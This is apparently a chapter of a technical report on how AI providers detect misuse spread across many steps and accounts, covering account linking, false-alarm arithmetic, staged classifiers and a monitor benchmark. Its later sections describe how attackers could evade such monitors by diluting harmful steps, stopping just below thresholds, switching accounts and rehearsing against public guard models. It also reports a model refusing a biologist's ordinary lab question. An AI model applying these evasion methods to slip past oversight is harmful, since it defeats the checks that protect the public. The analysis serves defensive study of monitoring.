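Linking unrelated users creates false evidence. The web developer from the discussion of inventories had about a 0.1 percent chance of completing an attack's inventory by accident in 20 sessions. If 50 such developers share an office address and the provider treats them as one source, their combined 1,000 sessions have a 98 percent chance of completing it.

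The opposite mistake is to treat an account as one person when it is not. Anthropic traced a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, to an account that turned out to be a reseller's relay. More than a dozen unrelated customers were using it, and together they exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. A detector that added up the evidence on that account would have combined the actions of unrelated people. In another case, criminals stole a company's access key and used it for about three weeks. Payment details and verified identity would both have pointed to the victim.

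Linking accounts also harms people who have good reasons to keep them separate, such as an employee who uses one for work and another for questions about an illness. To link steps across the two, a monitor has to store some information about both. But some business customers pay for zero data retention, under which the provider stores none of their content. A law firm might need this to protect its clients, but the operators of the life-sciences platform mentioned at the start used such a service to hide what their users were asking.

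Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biological capabilities will require account and institutional signals, as well as some data retention. A CUSUM would reduce the amount of data retained because it needs only one number per account, but if only that number were kept, a reviewer could not check an alarm against the original requests.

### What the companies say they do

The most detailed public reports of account linking concern distillation. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, obtained over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic linked the activity to the laboratories through network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. DeepSeek's accounts also shared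 payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests.

The company's September report describes a larger campaign by Alibaba, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Nearly 5,000 accounts in one pool used home internet addresses, disposable email and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned that pool, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to attribute this activity to an organisation and act against all of its accounts together. It can also require users it finds suspicious to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail.

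The enormous size of these campaigns made them easier to detect. At its peak, the pool that served Alibaba sent several hundred requests per account per day. Moonshot's relay sent almost 300,000 customer requests over ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. Anthropic still found it, presumably through account data, since the requests were ordinary questions from real customers. A decomposed attack with one or two steps per account would leave even less activity to compare.

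Other companies report similar adversaries. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who automate registration, cycle rapidly through trial accounts and use middleware to access premium models anonymously. Google says it disables malicious accounts. OpenAI (2025) linked several malware-writing accounts to one Russian-speaking operator who worked through proxies. After banning a scam network, OpenAI passed indicators to industry partners and took steps to make it harder for the group to return.

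OpenAI also uses account history to apply measures milder than a ban. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "safety context", a safeguard that combines safety signals from different conversations. Its *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company can make the model refuse more readily for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A provider can act on weaker evidence this way, because a user flagged by mistake loses some answers but keeps the account.

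Linking steps is harder when the users are another company's customers. Developers who build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, and OpenAI can block an identifier after suspicious biological or chemical requests. It then asks the developer to stop that person from opening a new account. OpenAI can recognize the person only by the identifier, so the block depends on the developer's own checks.

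Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 of the bans. The share of appeals that succeeded, 11 percent, isn't an error rate, because some wrongly banned users never appeal and an operator with thousands of throwaway accounts has no reason to. The total also covers every kind of violation, including access from unsupported countries. Cases of serious misuse get much closer attention. For one study of cyber misuse, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned over a year, which automated safeguards and human investigators had found.

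This evidence shows that companies can link accounts when the operation is large or its operators are careless. Nobody can count the networks that companies failed to link, and the published cases include few short attacks.

### Several providers, or none

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reported that the company was increasingly disrupting groups that seemed to use several AI models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) described the use of different models at different stages of an operation. Anthropic's September report describes one such case, a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three quarters of the profiles were secretly AI. Claude wrote the conversations, a second company's model suggested replies for the paid humans, and a third produced the pictures. Claude's instructions read like ordinary role-play, and no single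 exchange revealed the fraud.

Anthropic shared what it found with the other companies, but only after it had detected the operation on its own. Providers could in principle combine evidence earlier. Log-likelihood ratios add, so two companies that each hold 5 nats of evidence on the same person could exchange totals without sharing any requests. But they would need a common identifier for that person, which would let rival companies recognise each other's customers. Exchanging totals would also fail in the example where requests A and B are telling only as a pair, because if each company receives one of them, both totals are zero.

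US law addresses a similar problem in banking. A bank must report a customer's cash transactions if they add up to more than $10,000 in a day, even if no single deposit is that large. Since 1986 it has been a crime to break up a sum to avoid the report, which is known as structuring. The offence covers deposits spread over several banks, and it applies even if the money was obtained legally. The rule works because dollars are easy to add and banks have to identify their customers. But requests to a language model have no agreed unit, and a person who asks one question at a time is usually not trying to avoid anything.

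Suppliers of synthetic DNA are in a position closer to that of the AI companies, since many screen orders for dangerous sequences but each sees only its own orders. In a test made public in 2024, Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT used simple disguises to order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Most of the suppliers failed to stop the orders they received, so splitting doesn't fully explain the result. Pooling their records would have helped only if someone had first recognised the fragments.

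A DNA supplier at least receives an order, but someone who runs an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, sends no requests to a provider. In the experiments by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, the open-weight model GLM-5 solved 90 percent of the ten security puzzles alone. When it coordinated GPT-5.2 agents, it solved the same share with disguised jobs and all ten puzzles with undisguised ones. An attacker with GLM-5 would therefore have gained at most one puzzle in ten by using GPT-5.2, and without GPT-5.2 there would have been no steps for OpenAI to link.

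## False alarms when attackers are rare

A provider that has solved the linking problem and knows which steps belong together still has to find a handful of attackers among a very large number of innocent users. The fourth premise is that the provider can handle the false alarms. Whether it can depends at least as much on how rare attackers are as on how good the detector is.

### The base-rate problem

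When a condition is rare, even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is right for 99 percent of the sick and 99 percent of the healthy. Among a million people, the test finds 99 of the 100 who are sick, but it also flags 9,999 healthy people. A patient with a positive result therefore has only about a 1 percent chance of being sick. Most people guess a much higher number because they forget how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

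Axelsson then did the same arithmetic for software that looks for break-ins in computer logs. A small office network might log 100,000 events a day, two of which belong to break-ins. For two in three alarms to be right, even software that catches both can raise only one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events. At one false alarm per 1,000, only 2 percent of the alarms are right. Catching more break-ins makes less difference. At the lower false-alarm rate, 58 percent of alarms are right if the software catches 70 percent of break-ins, and 67 percent are right if it catches all of them.

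The number of false alarms that is tolerable depends on the people who have to read them. Nobody had studied this for intrusion detection, so Axelsson relied on research about operators in power stations and paper mills, and concluded that most would lose faith in a system that was wrong half the time. Several of the detectors Axelsson reviewed had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high for the office network, though a few came close to the target. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal.

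### One correct flag in 2,200

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a clustering monitor that caught 65.8 percent of distributed attacks and flagged 1.47 percent of benign conversations. If one conversation in 100,000 is an attack, 10 million conversations include 100 attacks. The monitor would flag about 66 of those and about 147,000 benign conversations, so about one flag in 2,200 would be correct. In the researchers' test, which had 100 benign conversations for each attack conversation, the same rates would make about three flags in ten correct.

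This calculation treats recall per campaign as if it were recall per conversation. A whole campaign counts as caught if one request is refused, so the monitor probably flags a smaller share of attack conversations than the calculation assumes, and the real ratio is probably worse.

This monitor is about 45 times as likely to flag an attack as a benign conversation, so a flag provides 3.8 nats of evidence. If the prior odds of an attack are 1 in 100,000, reaching even odds takes 11.5 nats. For half of its flags to be correct at the same recall, the monitor could flag only about seven in every million benign conversations.

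The figure of one in 100,000 is an assumption, and even the attackers a provider finds are hard to count. Anthropic identified about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity, according to the CNN report *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026). The company could not be certain whether the people behind them intended harm.

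### Twenty false alarms a day

A CUSUM with a strict threshold looks much more manageable. A million benign accounts that each make 20 requests a day produce 20 million steps. If the average run length is a million steps, the provider gets about 20 false alarms a day, which a small team could investigate. That is 7,300 false alarms a year, or fewer than one for every hundred accounts. If five attackers a day continued long enough to trigger an alarm, one alarm in five would point to a real attacker.

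The CUSUM does much better than the clustering monitor because it requires much more evidence before raising an alarm, and because the calculation assumes that its scores are exact. In a long attack, the added delay matters little, since detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the run length. The table uses the closer approximation from the discussion of change-point detection, with independent, normally distributed scores at 0.50 nats per step.

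| Average run length (steps) | False alarms per day | Average detection delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.2 | 33 |
| 1 million | 20 | 24 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 15 |
| 170 | 120,000 | 7 |

But a short attack may be over before the alarm. Because of the logarithm, each step the provider cuts from the delay multiplies the false alarms by about 1.65. To react within seven steps on average, the median length of the attacks in DecomposedHarm, the provider would have to accept 120,000 false alarms a day. An ordinary customer would trigger one every eight or nine days.

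Verifying that a detector has a run length of a million steps is also hard. A provider would have to observe three million benign steps without an alarm to be 95 percent confident of it. Real traffic contains some attackers, so someone has to investigate every alarm during the trial to determine whether it was false.

### Testing a million accounts at once

Ville's inequality can limit the chance of ever flagging a given benign account to one in a thousand, but that still allows a thousand false flags among a million accounts. The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of accounts. To keep the chance of even one false flag below 5 percent, the provider would raise the threshold for each test martingale from 1,000 to 20 million. On a log scale, the threshold rises from 6.9 to 16.8 nats, which takes about 20 more steps to reach at 0.50 nats per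 step.

Most providers can live with some false flags as long as they don't swamp the correct ones. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a criterion for this in 1995, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are wrong. A later version of their method works with the running scores of e-processes. The provider ranks its $N$ accounts by score and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th highest score is at least

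$$\frac{N}{\alpha k},$$

where $\alpha$ is the false discovery rate it will accept. It then flags the top $k$ accounts. With a million accounts and $\alpha = 0.2$, a single flagged account needs a score of 5 million, or 15.4 nats. Ten accounts need 500,000 each (13.1 nats), and a hundred need 50,000 each (10.8 nats).

The guarantee holds even if the accounts' scores depend on one another, which matters when one person runs several accounts. It also holds whenever the provider chooses to check, as long as each score would still be a fair bet for a gambler who could watch all the accounts. However, it covers only the accounts flagged at that moment, not every account ever flagged.

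Controlling the false discovery rate doesn't avoid the base-rate problem. If the flagged accounts are mostly attackers, $N/k$ is roughly one divided by the share of attackers among all accounts, so the rule sets its threshold from an estimate of how rare attackers are. If there are no attackers, every flag is wrong, and the rule limits the chance of flagging anyone to 20 percent.

Combining different kinds of misuse can undermine the method. Suppose the provider easily detects all 5,000 accounts in a distillation operation. Those accounts alone lower the score required to flag anyone to about 1,000. The provider could then also flag up to 1,250 innocent people, for instance on suspicion of building weapons, and still have a false discovery rate of 20 percent. It should therefore apply the rule separately to each kind of misuse.

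### Staged review

Staged review, in which a cheap detector passes a few cases to a more expensive one or to a person, can also reduce false alarms. For benign cases, the overall false-positive rate is

$$P(\text{first stage flags}) \times P(\text{second stage flags} \mid \text{first stage flags}).$$

In the earlier example, stages with false-positive rates of 5 and 2 percent had a combined rate of 0.1 percent, but only if their errors were independent. If the first stage also flags everyone the second would wrongly flag, the combined rate is still 2 percent. The first stage then saves a lot of computing but prevents no false alarms.

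Independent errors reduce false alarms, but they also reduce the share of attacks caught, because the provider acts only on activity that both stages flag. If each stage catches 90 percent of attacks, the two together catch 81 percent when their misses are independent and 90 percent when they miss the same attacks. Ideally, the two stages would catch the same attacks but never wrongly flag the same innocent people.

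Anthropic has published figures for a staged system on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which defends against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes while writing an answer, so it adds very little computation. Exchanges that score above a threshold go to a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score is a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores.

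The researchers ran this system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe forwarded about 5.5 percent of the traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05 percent of queries, or one in 2,000. The researchers also compared the system with three other designs and paid people to look for attacks that got past each one.

| Design | Computing cost (previous system = 100) | Real queries refused | Serious weaknesses found |
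|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system, separate checks on input and output | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier on every exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The final system uses about a fortieth of the computing needed to run one classifier on every exchange. Anthropic puts the extra computing at roughly 1 percent. But the system refuses slightly more real queries than the two designs above it in the table, so it saves computing without reducing false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05 percent refusal rate with the 0.38 percent reported in an earlier paper, which makes the improvement look larger than a comparison with the 0.073 percent in the table would. The last three designs had too few serious weaknesses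 to show which is the most robust.

Even if a system refuses only one query in 2,000, most of its refusals will be wrong if attackers are rare enough. If one query in 100,000 were an attack and the system caught every attack, one refusal in 50 would be right.

Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, and that averaging the probe and the classifier worked better than averaging two classifiers. But they measured agreement on jailbreak attempts, so the result is little evidence of whether the two stages would flag different innocent people. They also report that the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the classifiers did, so an honest biologist's requests are probably more likely than most users' to reach the second stage.

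The system reads each exchange in the context of its conversation, but it has no memory of other conversations. Its use shows that staged review is practical on a large scale, but not whether a first stage would forward the steps of a decomposed attack for further review. The clustering monitor's false-alarm rate of 1.47 percent already reflects a language model's review, so another stage would help only if it had new information. If a person with access to account records could dismiss 109 of every 110 innocent flags without dismissing a real attack, about one in 21 of the remaining flags would be correct, but that person would first have to review all 147,000.

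### The Oxford benchmark

All these calculations count a flag as correct wherever it falls in an attack. The benchmark that Pramod and colleagues at Oxford published in October 2026 also tests whether it comes at the right time. It contains about 6,200 transcripts of conversations with AI agents:

| Type of conversation | Number |
|---|---|
| Decomposed attacks | 582 |
| Benign counterparts | 583 |
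| Decomposed attacks with benign requests mixed in | 582 |
| Decomposed attacks that the agent refuses partway | 1,644 |
| Prompt injections, including ones the agent ignores | 2,828 |

The users' requests in the decomposed attacks come from DecomposedHarm. A single model, Gemma 4, wrote the agent's replies and simulated its tools, so the conversations may be more alike than real ones.

The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen prompted a general language model to rate suspicion from 1 to 10, and three used specialised guard models. The main results use Gemma 4 as the monitor too, with a threshold that flags at most 10 percent of benign conversations. The last column gives the share of decomposed attacks first flagged inside the harm window, which runs from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until the attacker's goal is complete.

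| What the monitor judges | AUC | Recall | First flag in the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, read alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The user's intent, from the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that a first model call picks out of the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

The monitor with the highest AUC has the worst timing in the table. It scores the user's messages as well as the agent's, and its first flag often falls on the request just before the agent commits to anything harmful. When Pramod and colleagues counted only its scores for the agent's messages, the share in the window rose from 17 to 41 percent.

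The 50 percent figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best result on the test data. With a threshold fixed beforehand, it drops to 38 percent. Qwen3.6, another open model, reached 56 percent on the attacks without extra benign requests, again with the most favourable threshold.

Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. The researchers examined 21 early flags and found that 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting a phishing email or looking up a target's passwords, which their labelling rules place before the harm window. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, where the label was slightly late, and one had no basis. A provider that wants to stop attackers would want most of these flags, but innocent people do some of the same things. For example, a company might draft a fake phishing email to train its staff.

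The refused attacks test whether a monitor detects the agent's refusal. Each is identical to a successful attack until the agent refuses. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of these conversations with most models. All of those flags came before the refusal, so they are largely the same early flags. The monitor that judged the user's intent flagged 82 to 99 percent of the conversations with nearly every model, and usually rated the refusal itself at 8 or 9 out of 10.

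These flags are false alarms if the provider uses them to stop the agent, because the agent was not going to do anything harmful. But the user was still attempting an attack, so a detector that accumulates evidence about the account should count the conversation against the user.

A false-flag rate of 10 percent on benign conversations is also far too high for ordinary traffic. If one conversation in 100,000 is an attack, the monitor with 96 percent recall is right about once in 10,500 flags. Lowering the limit to 2 percent leaves five of the six main results for Gemma 4, across decomposed attacks and injections, with no usable threshold, because the monitor gives its highest score to more than 2 percent of benign conversations. Everyday traffic might produce fewer false flags, since the benign conversations were designed as counterparts to attacks. The benchmark can't measure how many fewer,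 because it evaluates the monitors on only 525 benign conversations for decomposed attacks, where a single false flag is a rate of 0.2 percent.

### Who gets flagged

False alarms fall repeatedly on the same people, which an average false-positive rate hides. The programmer who moved into network testing set off a false alarm after about 220 steps on average, although the threshold guarantees an average of at least a million steps for anyone who fits the provider's model. If 1 percent of a million accounts belong to people like this programmer, those accounts set off about 900 false alarms a day, compared with at most 20 from all the others.

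OpenAI has warned that its monitors may affect developers and security professionals "while we calibrate our policies and classifiers". In an example OpenAI published for GPT-5.5, a default user who asks for code to demonstrate a known vulnerability gets a notice that the chat was flagged, or an offer of defensive help. A user with trusted access gets the code.

Biologists have similar trouble. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes how Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, asked several models how saponin, a plant compound, breaks open human cells in patient samples. The technique is used in clinical metagenomics (sequencing the genetic material in a sample to find microbes). Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Claude Opus 5 and four open-weight models all answered. Quick rated the best two open models above Opus 5, and an answer from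 one of those two cost five cents.

This is one prompt from one frustrated expert, so it doesn't show how often such refusals happen. But it illustrates a problem that a false-positive rate doesn't measure. After a refusal, a researcher or an attacker can take the question to an open-weight model.

### Responses short of a ban

How many false alarms a provider can accept depends on what happens to the people it flags. Let $C$ be the harm that a response does to an innocent user and $B$ the harm that it prevents when the user is an attacker. If $p$ is the probability that the user is an attacker, the response is worth it when

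$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{C}{B}.$$

Suppose a short delay does one ten-thousandth as much harm to an innocent user as a ban, but prevents a tenth as much misuse. The odds needed to justify a delay are then a thousand times lower than for a ban. A delay therefore needs 6.9 fewer nats of evidence, so at 0.50 nats per step the provider can start delaying answers about 14 steps before it could justify a ban. For short attacks, a mild response may be the only one that arrives in time. An attack of seven steps raises the odds from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 30, which is too low for a ban but could be enough for an extra check.

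The harm from the clustering monitor's false alarms depends on how the provider responds to a flag. If each flag led to a ban, the provider would ban about 2,200 innocent users for every attack it caught, assuming each conversation came from a different person. If each flag led to a ten-second check, innocent users would wait about six hours in total for every attack caught.

Besides making its models refuse flagged users more readily, OpenAI delays some answers. According to an OpenAI help page, some GPT-5.6 models pause for an additional automated check when a request about cybersecurity or biology looks risky. If an account has recently made many such requests, the checks can temporarily apply to all its requests, including those on other subjects. The company says that a notice about these checks does not by itself mean that the user has broken its rules. In some cases the user can skip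 the wait by sending the request to a faster, less capable model. An attacker who does this gets less help with misuse than the stronger model could give.

The account-level checks end once recent activity no longer looks risky, but new risky-looking requests extend them. They would soon end for a novelist who spent a weekend researching a thriller. The hospital's security tester, who sends such requests every working day, might never be free of the checks without approval for trusted access. OpenAI says that even approved users remain subject to other safeguards.

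## Attackers who adapt to the detector

Most of the attackers in the experiments and calculations so far did not try to evade detection. The fifth premise is that attackers who know about the detector cannot easily remove the evidence it relies on. Testing this premise requires measuring how much evidence an adaptation removes and how much harder it makes the attack.

### Dilution

As in the discussion of interrupted attacks, an attacker who makes only one step in ten harmful reduces the evidence per step from 0.50 to about 0.007 nats, if scores are normally distributed. With the same false-positive rate of 0.001 per account and miss probability of 0.1, the SPRT from the earlier example then needs about 810 steps instead of 12, and about 81 of them are harmful.

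| Harmful share of steps | Nats per step | Steps until a decision | Harmful steps among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.14 | 43 | 21 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.0073 | 810 | 81 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.000084 | 70,000 | 700 |

These figures flatter the provider, because they assume that it knows the harmful share and has tuned its test accordingly.

The evidence falls so fast because dilution makes harmful steps rarer and also makes each suspicious score less informative. Suppose a score is 2.7 times as probable from a harmful step as from a benign one. If all of the attacker's steps are harmful, this score multiplies the odds of an attack by 2.7. If only a tenth are harmful, it multiplies the odds by $0.9 + 0.1 \times 2.7 \approx 1.17$, because even an attacker's score most likely came from a benign step.

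In symbols, let $\varepsilon$ be the harmful share, so that the attacker's steps follow the mixture $(1-\varepsilon)q + \varepsilon p$. For small $\varepsilon$, the evidence per step is approximately

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\chi^2, \quad\text{where}\quad \chi^2 = \sum_x \frac{(p(x)-q(x))^2}{q(x)}.$$

The evidence has no term proportional to $\varepsilon$ because some scores become more common and others rarer, and these changes cancel to first order since the probabilities still add up to one. Halving the harmful share $\varepsilon$ therefore cuts the evidence to about a quarter. In the example, $\chi^2$ is about 1.7.

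### The square-root law

If $k$ of an account's $n$ steps are harmful, then $\varepsilon = k/n$, and the total evidence is about

$$n \cdot \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^2 \chi^2 = \frac{k^2\chi^2}{2n}.$$

To keep this total fixed as the stream gets longer, the attacker can increase $k$ only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, even the best possible detector misses nine attackers in ten if the total stays below about 1.6 nats. With the scores in the example, that allows roughly $1.4\sqrt{n}$ harmful steps, or 140 in a stream of 10,000 and 1,400 in a stream of a million.

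Engineers call this the square-root law of covert communication. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) proved it in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* for a radio operator who wants to send a message without a warden noticing any transmission. The operator transmits so faintly that the signal disappears in the noise. Over $n$ uses of the channel, the operator can send on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ bits while the warden does hardly better than guessing whether anything was sent. The warden may know the method and the signal strength, but not the secret codebook the operator shares with the receiver. Similarly, a provider may know how an attacker works and what share of the steps is harmful, but not which steps.

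The theorem also shows that an operator who tries to send more than that is either caught with near certainty as $n$ grows or sends a message that the receiver cannot decode reliably. Similarly, an attacker who keeps the harmful share constant, however small, is eventually caught if the provider's model is right.

Steganography, the hiding of messages inside innocent files, gives a closer parallel. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker imagined a criminal who hides data in some of the pictures on a computer, and an investigator who pools the results of a weak single-picture detector. The detector scores have the same mixture distribution as in dilution, and for most of the pooling methods Ker analysed, the amount that can safely be hidden grows with the square root of the number of pictures. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested a related prediction,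 that the capacity of a single picture grows with the square root of its size. The results followed this law closely in experiments with three hiding methods and four ways of detecting them.

All of this assumes that the attacker knows in advance how long the stream will be. An attacker with no planned end has to keep lowering the share of harmful steps to evade a test that never stops, such as one based on Ville's inequality. The number of harmful steps the attacker can hide then grows somewhat more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$.

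### When the law fails

In *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015) worked out when the square-root law applies. If a signal can produce an output that the warden never observes when the transmitter is off, the divergence is infinite, and a transmitter must never use that signal if it is to stay hidden. Likewise, if an attack requires a step that no benign user ever takes, no amount of other traffic can hide that step.

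Dilution also helps the attacker little when harmful steps contain signs that are very rare, but not unknown, in benign use. In an earlier example, one attacker step in five contained a giveaway that appears in one benign step in 10,000. Without dilution, one giveaway is enough to raise an alarm, and it takes about five steps to appear. If only one step in ten is harmful, the alarm needs two giveaways, which take about 100 steps to appear, ten of them harmful. Dilution thus gains the attacker five harmful steps, compared with 69 when scores were normally distributed. A provider worried about dilution should therefore look for rare, strong signs rather than slight average differences.

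The law can also fail in ways that help the attacker. Wang and colleagues show that if the available signals can be mixed so that their combined output looks exactly like silence, the hidden message can grow in proportion to $n$. Requests A and B are an example of this when the monitor scores requests one at a time, so an attacker can keep sending them indefinitely without being noticed.

Attackers rarely know enough to imitate innocent use perfectly. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) notes that steganography can be perfectly secure only if the sender knows the distribution of innocent files. A model provider's customers do not know what other customers ask, although public collections such as WildChat give them some idea. Attackers also have less freedom than steganographers, because they need particular answers and cannot choose their harmful requests purely for how ordinary they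 look.

Providers also don't know what each customer's innocent work looks like, which matters at least as much. According to *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026), a warden who is similarly unsure of the channel's statistics can lose the protection of the square-root law, so that covert messages get through at a constant rate. If honest programmers make anywhere between 0 and 2 percent of their requests about breaking into systems, an attacker who keeps to 1 percent stays within the normal range however long the account exists. The same paper lists a friendly jammer, someone who adds noise on purpose, as another way around the law. Unrelated customers' requests provided similar noise for the reseller that mixed them with distillation traffic.

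Ker found a related problem in experiments with 14,000 photographs. Pooling worked well as long as the detector's average score on pictures without hidden data was close to zero, and for these photographs this bias was only 0.00018. For some other kinds of picture it was 0.005 or more, which caused many false positives in the pooled tests because a small constant bias looks the same as a little hidden data in every picture.

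With the test tuned to one harmful step in ten, the total also rises for a benign user whose scores average a tenth of a standard deviation too high. It rises by about 0.003 nats per request, nearly half as fast as for the attacker. To catch heavily diluted attacks, a provider would need to know each customer's normal behaviour more precisely than seems realistic.

For these reasons, the square-root law is better treated as a benchmark than as a prediction. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises taking such results "with a pinch of salt", because some reasonable models allow linear growth. *Fundamental Limits of Covert Communication over Classical-Quantum Channels* (2016) lists cases ranging from no covert communication to communication at a constant rate.

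### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker who knows both the score and the threshold can stop just short of the alarm and continue from another account, without needing dilution. At 0.50 nats per step and a threshold of 6.9 nats, an account can take about 14 harmful steps before the alarm. With CUSUM, the attacker can also keep the same account and make benign requests until the total falls back to zero.

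Attackers don't usually know the threshold, but they can infer something about it from refusals and bans. If a detector judges each request separately and always in the same way, an attacker can keep rewording a request until it gets through. A stateful monitor makes this harder because it keeps a record of failed attempts, as in the two-month red-teaming exercise by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues. However, adaptive attackers defeated earlier stateful detectors built to catch people probing image classifiers with a series of similar queries, as Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues recount.

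*Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) measures how much a sender who hides messages in photographs gains from knowing the exact detector. The sender uses a detector to find photographs in which hidden data is hard to detect, and the warden, who looks for hidden messages, uses either the same detector or a different one. For batches of 16 to 4,096 photographs, the study measured how much data the sender could hide at a fixed risk of detection and fitted a curve proportional to $n^\gamma$, where $n$ is the number of photographs in the batch.

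When both sides used the same detector and the sender spread the data cautiously, $\gamma$ was between 0.77 and 0.85, well above the 0.5 predicted by the square-root law. Dworetzky and Fridrich attribute this to the many photographs that produce almost no response in the detector, which let the sender hide data with little risk of detection. A language-model monitor would have the same weakness if it gave some types of harmful request the same scores as benign ones.

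The sender usually did worse when the warden used a different detector. The largest loss came when the sender relied on the weakest of the four detectors and completely filled the photographs that seemed safest. $\gamma$ then fell as low as 0.13, meaning that 256 times as many photographs could safely carry only about twice as much data. This aggressive method could do worse even when the warden's detector was no better than the sender's. But the cautious sender lost nothing when the warden had the weakest detector, so using a different detector does not always help the warden. An attacker who rehearses with a public guard model would probably gain less against a provider whose own classifier is private and makes different mistakes.

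Evaluations of stateful monitors published in 2026 differ in how much the attacker knew. In the red-teaming exercise, the attackers could read the monitor's scores and reset its memory of their earlier attempts, which would be hard for an outsider to arrange. Azarafrooz's attacks were reworded to get past a monitor that reads one session at a time, not the selection method that worked best against them. *Magnet* assumes an attacker who does not adapt. It also sends every subtask of an attack to models from one family, and its developers expect an attacker to do better by choosing the least suspicious model for each subtask.

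### Tests for the least favourable attacker

One defence against attackers who adapt is to design the test for the attacker who is hardest to catch, an approach Peter Huber developed in 1965. The designer allows a family of distributions for each hypothesis rather than a single one, finds the two distributions, one from each family, that are hardest to tell apart (the least favourable pair), and builds the likelihood ratio from them. The test's error rates are no higher for any other distribution in the families.

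If the family consists of attackers who make at least a tenth of their steps harmful, the least favourable one makes exactly a tenth harmful. A test built for that attacker will also catch those who make more of their steps harmful, but slowly. Against an undiluted attack, it gains only 0.13 nats of evidence per step and needs about 52 steps to raise the alarm, compared with 14 for a test designed for undiluted attacks.

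The provider can avoid most of this loss, without having to guess the harmful share in advance, by running test martingales for several shares and averaging their scores. With the four shares in the table above, averaging loses at most $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$ nats, which adds about three steps for an undiluted attack. Averaging doesn't reduce the 810 steps, which are due to a lack of evidence rather than bad tuning.

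Huber's main concern was contamination, in which a small part of the data can follow any distribution. The least favourable test then caps the likelihood ratio so that no single observation can determine the result. For a provider, this protects an innocent user who makes one bizarre request, but it also weakens the rare giveaways that best resist dilution. If the provider allows 1 percent of a benign user's steps to be arbitrary, the giveaway in the example could appear in about 1 percent of benign steps instead of 0.01 percent. The evidence per undiluted step falls from 1.34 to 0.43 nats. An attacker who makes one step in a hundred harmful then fits the definition of a benign user, and no test that respects that definition can detect this attacker better than chance.

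### Random thresholds and audits

An attacker who stops just below a fixed threshold is never flagged. If the threshold varies secretly from account to account, there is no level at which stopping is entirely safe, but the gain is limited. Suppose that an attacker always stops before the likelihood ratio exceeds $m$. Every stream this attacker produces is then at most $m$ times as probable from the attacker as from a benign user. A rule that flags a share $\alpha$ of benign accounts can therefore flag this attacker with probability at most

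$$\alpha m,$$

however it uses randomness. At $\alpha = 0.001$, an attacker who stops at 5 nats faces a risk of at most 15 percent, and one who stops at 3.5 nats a risk of at most 3.3 percent. Reaching the 15 percent would use up the whole allowance of false positives at that level, leaving none for catching attackers who go further. A fixed threshold is better against attackers who don't know about it, and a random one against those who do.

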